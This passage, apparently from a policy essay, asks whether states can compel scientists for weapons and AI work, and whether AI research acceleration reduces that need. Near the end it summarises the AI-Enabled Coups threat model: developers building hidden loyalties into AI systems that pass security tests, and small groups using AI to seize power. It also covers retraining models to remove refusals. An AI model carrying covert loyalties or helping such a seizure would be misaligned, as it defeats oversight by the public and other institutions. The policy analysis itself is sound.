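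Some of the fears were justified. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet bioweapons institute, wrote in his memoirs that in 1992 he was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) discusses Vyacheslav Danilenko, a veteran of a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, whom others suspected of helping Iran, which he denied. But the National Academies concluded in 1996 that the large exodus people had feared had not happened. They attributed this to the grants, Russian controls and the scientists' loyalty to their country.

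The best evidence on what the grants did is a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, puts the share at 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among those without.

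Half the sample had received grants, so the margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 6 points either way, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The lecture's overall figure of 21 per cent is higher than the 18 or 19 per cent that combining the two groups gives. Perhaps Ball and Gerber adjusted it because grant holders were over-represented in the sample.

It is less certain whether the grants caused the difference. Scientists who win Western grants tend to be better known abroad, and may have had better options than North Korea. Scientists who applied for grants and failed would be a fairer comparison group, but they were only 12 per cent of the sample, or about 70 people. The survey also measured only stated willingness, and the grant-making centre's own programme paid for it. Most seriously, Russia's atomic ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many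 of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Still, scientists in the sample who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the others.

The centre's officials told the National Academies that the grants were meant to lower the risk of weapons work spreading, and never to stop all such work inside the former Soviet Union. A scientist could do civilian research on a grant and still help the Russian military. Knowledge could also reach other countries without anyone emigrating. In 1998, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson, 2000).

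This cost little because the scientists were poor and mostly wanted to stay where they were. A modest grant could not keep a leading AI researcher out of a rival's laboratory, but it might work for AI specialists in a country whose economy has collapsed, or for those a large laboratory has just laid off.

### What Soviet prison bureaus produced

Few democracies can order a researcher to work. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, but the act expressly excludes employment contracts, so a company's engineers can resign. More coercive states can make researchers come to work and put in the hours, and can check that they do. It is harder to force them to produce original ideas, as the Soviet Union found with its captured German specialists, or to report honestly.

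The Soviet secret police ran design bureaus staffed by prisoners, known as *sharashkas*. In 1930, in one of the first, Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitry Grigorovich designed the I-5 fighter, and factories built about 800. At the end of the decade the police gathered aircraft designers arrested in Stalin's purges in a Moscow bureau called TsKB-29. Vladimir Petlyakov's team there designed a high-altitude fighter and then, on orders, turned it into the Pe-2 dive bomber in about six weeks. Factories built more than 11,000, and it became one of the main Soviet bombers of the war. Andrei Tupolev's team in the same bureau designed the Tu-2, another successful bomber.

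These are counterexamples to the idea that coerced people can't be creative. Leonid Kerber, an engineer who worked in the bureau, recalls in *Stalin's Aviation Gulag* that Beria, the secret police chief, wanted a four-engined dive bomber. Tupolev, though a prisoner, told him it was a bad idea, argued for a smaller aircraft and eventually got his way.

The prisoners had two reasons to work hard. They could hope for release, since the police freed Petlyakov in 1940 after his aircraft had flown, and Tupolev in 1941. Their country was also about to fight for its survival. The Germans taken in Osoaviakhim had neither incentive. Captives seem to do good work when promised freedom, as long as they believe the promise.

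But the fair comparison is with what the same designers would have produced if they had been free. Tupolev already led one of the country's main design teams before his arrest, so the prison bureau recovered only part of what the purge had taken. Some of the loss was permanent, because in 1938 the police shot Ivan Kleymenov and Georgy Langemak, who had led the institute that developed the Katyusha rocket launcher, and the aircraft designer Konstantin Kalinin. They sent Korolev, the future missile designer, to a gold mine in the Far East, where he nearly died. The purge was probably one reason Soviet rocketry lagged so far behind Germany's in 1945, along with the army's preference for short-range rockets.

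Fear also discouraged scientists who were not prisoners from taking risks. By 1949 Khariton's team had its own idea for an atomic bomb, but it tested a copy of the American one first. Khariton later wrote that the Soviet design, tested in 1951, was almost half the weight of the copy and twice as powerful. Fear of Beria explains only some of the delay, because copying a proven bomb was also the sensible choice for a government in a hurry.

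### Conscription in Israel

Israel conscripts most Jewish men and women at 18, apart from the ultra-Orthodox, and its army picks the most technically gifted before any employer or university can. Its signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, takes many of them. The Talpiot programme selects about 50 a year, puts them through a science degree and places them in military research.

Conscription meets two of the four conditions for a usable researcher almost automatically, because the recruits are present and the army screens them young. But the most demanding schemes are partly voluntary, because the state uses conscription to find talented people and then persuades them to serve longer. Talpiot's recruits, for example, agree to serve for about nine years, roughly three times the normal term, in return for training and prestige.

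Reserve duty gives the state access to people with commercial experience. The Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2025 that Unit 8200 had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, with help from reservists who worked for companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. A country without conscription would have had to hire those people or persuade their employers to lend them.

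Conscripts can still refuse. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200 signed a public letter saying they would no longer take part in surveillance of Palestinians. They were a tiny share of the unit's thousands of members, and their refusal did not stop the surveillance.

People also seem to report honestly under conscription. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched a plan for invading Israel, and that a colonel dismissed the warning. She was an experienced analyst, not a new conscript, but the army's culture allowed her to write down what she thought.

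Compelling people at home doesn't secure the cooperation of companies abroad. The Israeli military relied heavily on American cloud services and AI models after October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' calls on the company's servers. Conscription also doesn't keep people in the country once they have served. Israel's Innovation Authority counted about 8,300 technology workers who left for long stays abroad between October 2023 and July 2024, roughly 2 per cent of the industry.

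### China's military and the civilian laboratories

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in the 2010s, and the Chinese state has strong legal powers to support it. A 2017 law, for example, obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. Outsiders rarely learn how often officials use such powers on AI researchers. They can also infer little about researchers' willingness from the absence of petitions like the one at Google, because signing one in China could end a career.

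Much of China's military-civil fusion policy aims to fix weak links between the army and private industry. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials often mistook the policy's ambitions for results. There has been progress since then. CSET studied nearly 3,000 Chinese military contract notices related to AI from 2023 and 2024 and found many newer private firms among the winners, alongside state arms makers and research institutes. Those firms had bid for the work, so the government seems to be buying their help more than compelling it.

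The army's shortage of skilled people suggests that compulsion has limits even in China. Chinese law provides for conscription, but the army fills its ranks mostly with volunteers and has tried hard to attract graduates. A scholarship scheme that paid students at civilian universities in return for military service stopped taking new entrants in 2017, and the army has since recruited more civilian specialists through open competitions. Chinese military newspapers have also complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. An army needs capable commanders as well as programmers to use AI well.

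China's state arms companies also have trouble recruiting. A CSET study of 2019 graduates from 29 leading Chinese universities found that roughly three quarters of those who joined state defence companies came from seven universities with long-standing military ties. Graduates of the other 22 mostly chose different employers. Open-weight models make this less of a handicap. Reuters reported in 2025 that Norinco, a state arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that ran on a model from the laboratory DeepSeek.

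China has been more willing to use compulsion to stop AI researchers from leaving. Senior staff must report foreign trips, and the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets or that the Americans would detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

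The Soviet Union went further with the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. In 1934, after he had worked in Cambridge for 13 years, the government refused to let him return there from a visit home. It bought his Cambridge equipment and built him an institute in Moscow, where he discovered superfluidity, which won him a Nobel Prize, and developed a method of producing oxygen that industry used during the war. The state gained first-class research by keeping him, but when it put him on the atomic bomb committee under Beria in 1945, he quarrelled with Beria, complained to Stalin and left the project within months. He lost his institute in 1946. The project continued without him, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

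## Does AI that does research reduce the need for willing people?

AI that does research lets a smaller team of willing researchers do more, so refusals hinder a state less in the kinds of work AI does well. The state still needs consent, but now from the company that makes the model and the few engineers who adapt it for military use.

### How much AI speeds up researchers

AI models now write most of the code at leading laboratories. The best evidence of how this affects research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per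 cent of the acceleration.

Neither number is precise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. In METR's favour, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

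A more specific objection to the 80 per cent is that some of the acceleration may have come from extra computing power. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, and tests need computing power, so Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's own share to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli's calculation concerns the power used for experiments. If Anthropic made two years of progress in one, AI would account for about ten months of the extra year by METR's estimate and fewer than six by Tadepalli's.

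Even so, the effect on individual researchers could be very large. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates it by working backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only software has sped up, it must be improving two to three times as fast to explain the doubling. Better software needs both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

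Thomas Kwa, also at METR, has examined how much researchers gain from faster coding when other work is the bottleneck. If a researcher spent half their time coding and nothing else sped up, even instant coding would only double their output. A tenfold gain therefore requires AI to help with much of the thinking and checking too.

### Multiplying people or replacing them

A tenfold speed-up does not by itself make a state less vulnerable to refusals. Suppose 100 researchers each work ten times as fast, and output grows with labour to the power 0.55, the figure Tadepalli uses. If 20 of them resign, labour falls by a fifth and output by about 12 per cent, the same as without AI. If AI systems instead do the work of 900 researchers on their own, alongside the 100, then 20 resignations reduce total labour by 2 per cent and output by about 1 per cent.

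Anthropic appears closer to the first case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life".

AI that lets each researcher do more still helps a ministry that wants a fixed amount of work done. The ministry in the earlier example had only 17 usable people to lead 20 projects, so if AI lets each of them lead two, the shortage disappears. AI helps much less against a rival with equally good AI, because the rival's researchers also work faster and the side with more willing people keeps its advantage.

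### Can a model choose the experiments?

Replacing researchers would require AI to decide what to try, not only to write the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, did the programming. For comparison, 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one NVIDIA chip, but could not use AI to plan experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

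Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the recent gains came mostly from reaching good answers sooner.

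These tasks are easier to score than most military ones because each came with a quick, reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. However, the experts had worked with the measure, and a drop on four tasks could be chance. An engineer designing an autopilot for use under jamming has no such measure, because nobody knows exactly how the enemy will jam it. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, which is a serious weakness when testing weapons.

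None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea; they mostly tuned or combined published methods. The experts' submissions contained no new ideas either, so the test can't show whether people are still needed for inventions. It does suggest that a ministry could hand over a good deal of competent, routine experimental work to AI.

### Consent moves to the model and its maker

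Opus 5.5 declined one of the eight tasks, so its score covers only seven. Developers train commercial models to turn down some requests, so a ministry that replaces reluctant engineers with a model may be limited by the developer's rules instead.

A manager has to persuade or replace reluctant engineers one at a time, but a small team can retrain a model that refuses defence work, and the change then applies to every copy. If the company that makes the model is willing to retrain it, the military can get the refusals removed quickly. Otherwise every copy keeps refusing, and the military needs another supplier.

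The Pentagon understood this, as its request to OpenAI shows. The contract document that Biddle obtained defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", and lists testing, evaluating and refining them among the things OpenAI would deliver. OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts, but neither side has published the final text. An agreement of 27 February, which extended the work to classified networks, has the same heading about refining the models, but the text beneath it is blacked out.

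The document is good evidence of what the department wanted, since OpenAI says the department proposed the wording, but it is weak evidence of what the department received.

The department has an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals. Safeguards written for the public can block legitimate military work, such as planning the defence of a base, and an officer can't wait for a company to reconsider its policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. She also thinks the state, not private companies, should settle questions about the conduct of war, so leaving the decision to OpenAI would not satisfy her either.

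Sam Altman said that OpenAI had built safeguards into the deployment and that its agreement with the Pentagon requires human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). A news summary, *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'*, reports that the company retains full discretion over its safety systems. But Biddle reads the deal as permitting any use the government considers legal. If that is right, the company consented once, when it signed, and its researchers have no later chance to give or refuse their own consent.

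### The check that many people provided

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a government that no longer needs many people's cooperation also loses a restraint. Until now, a small group trying to seize power has needed soldiers, officials and technicians to go along, and enough refusals could stop it. In August 1991, for example, a KGB special unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of those people, a leader would only need to control the systems.

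Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that pass security tests. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, such as weapons design or cyberattack. The third is the most relevant to research, because a project with few human researchers also has few people who could object or warn anyone. Google's staff could protest against Project Maven in 2018 only because some of them knew about it.

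The argument concerns AI considerably more capable than today's, and it may overstate how well human refusal works as a check. Most soldiers and engineers do as they are asked, and very few of the Google employees who signed the petition resigned. A model reliably trained to decline unlawful orders might refuse them more dependably than a frightened conscript would. Davidson and colleagues want rules requiring models to decline such orders, along with audits for hidden loyalties and purchases from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon already buys from several suppliers, though for other reasons. A request for as few refusals as possible conflicts with the proposed rules unless it exempts illegal orders.

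### Fewer people, harder to replace

The people who adapt and test military models could gain influence as their number falls. If one engineer with AI does the work of ten, a single resignation removes ten people's work, along with anything the engineer knew but had not written down.

Small teams are also more exposed to chance. In the earlier example of a battlefield project, about 34 per cent of skilled people were both citizens and willing. If a task needs 20 people and 100 have the skill, the chance of finding too few is about one in a thousand. If AI cuts the need to two people, but only ten can direct AI well enough to do the job, the chance of a shortage is about one in ten. If all 100 can learn to direct it, a shortage becomes almost impossible. The effect of refusals therefore depends on how widely the ability to direct AI spreads, and nobody has measured this for military work.

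Clearances also limit the gain. According to the summary of OpenAI's terms, cleared personnel must be involved in its classified deployment. An engineer who codes ten times as fast still waits an average of eight months for a Top Secret clearance, and the data and hardware stay on networks that uncleared colleagues can't access.

The people whose speed-up METR measured also have the best tools. Anthropic's researchers use models that the company has not released. Engineers on government networks have weaker ones, if the official who could not build agents on the Pentagon's portal is typical. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic's models from its contracts since its dispute with the company. The gains may take months or years to reach the people who fit AI to weapons.

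The Pentagon also faced a half-year switch away from Claude even though AI can write code, probably because faster programming does little to shorten security approvals and retraining.

### What evidence would decide

The most direct evidence would come from what happens after engineers leave. If several left a team that adapts models to classified systems and the next version still arrived on time, AI would be replacing people in a way that makes refusals to do defence work less effective. A long delay would mean the remaining specialists matter more than before. Companies know when engineers left and when versions arrived, but they rarely publish those dates, and secrecy rules cover some of them.

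The department could see the trend in staffing records without waiting for someone to resign. It could ask suppliers how many cleared engineers worked on each system they delivered. If deliveries doubled while the total number of engineers stayed level, the same pool of willing people would be producing more. It would also help to know how many applicants could do those jobs, since a small team is only vulnerable if its members are hard to replace.

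A version of TasteVal built on military problems that lack a ready measure of success and involve some classified data would test whether the models' advantage holds outside well-defined research tasks. Repeating METR's study at a laboratory whose headcount had stopped growing would help show whether AI replaces researchers or increases the need for them to direct it.

Evidence about consent is easier to obtain because it already exists in writing. The final text of OpenAI's contract would show whether the company can still refuse a particular military use. If the company can't, the decision rests with the department and the engineers who maintain the model for it.
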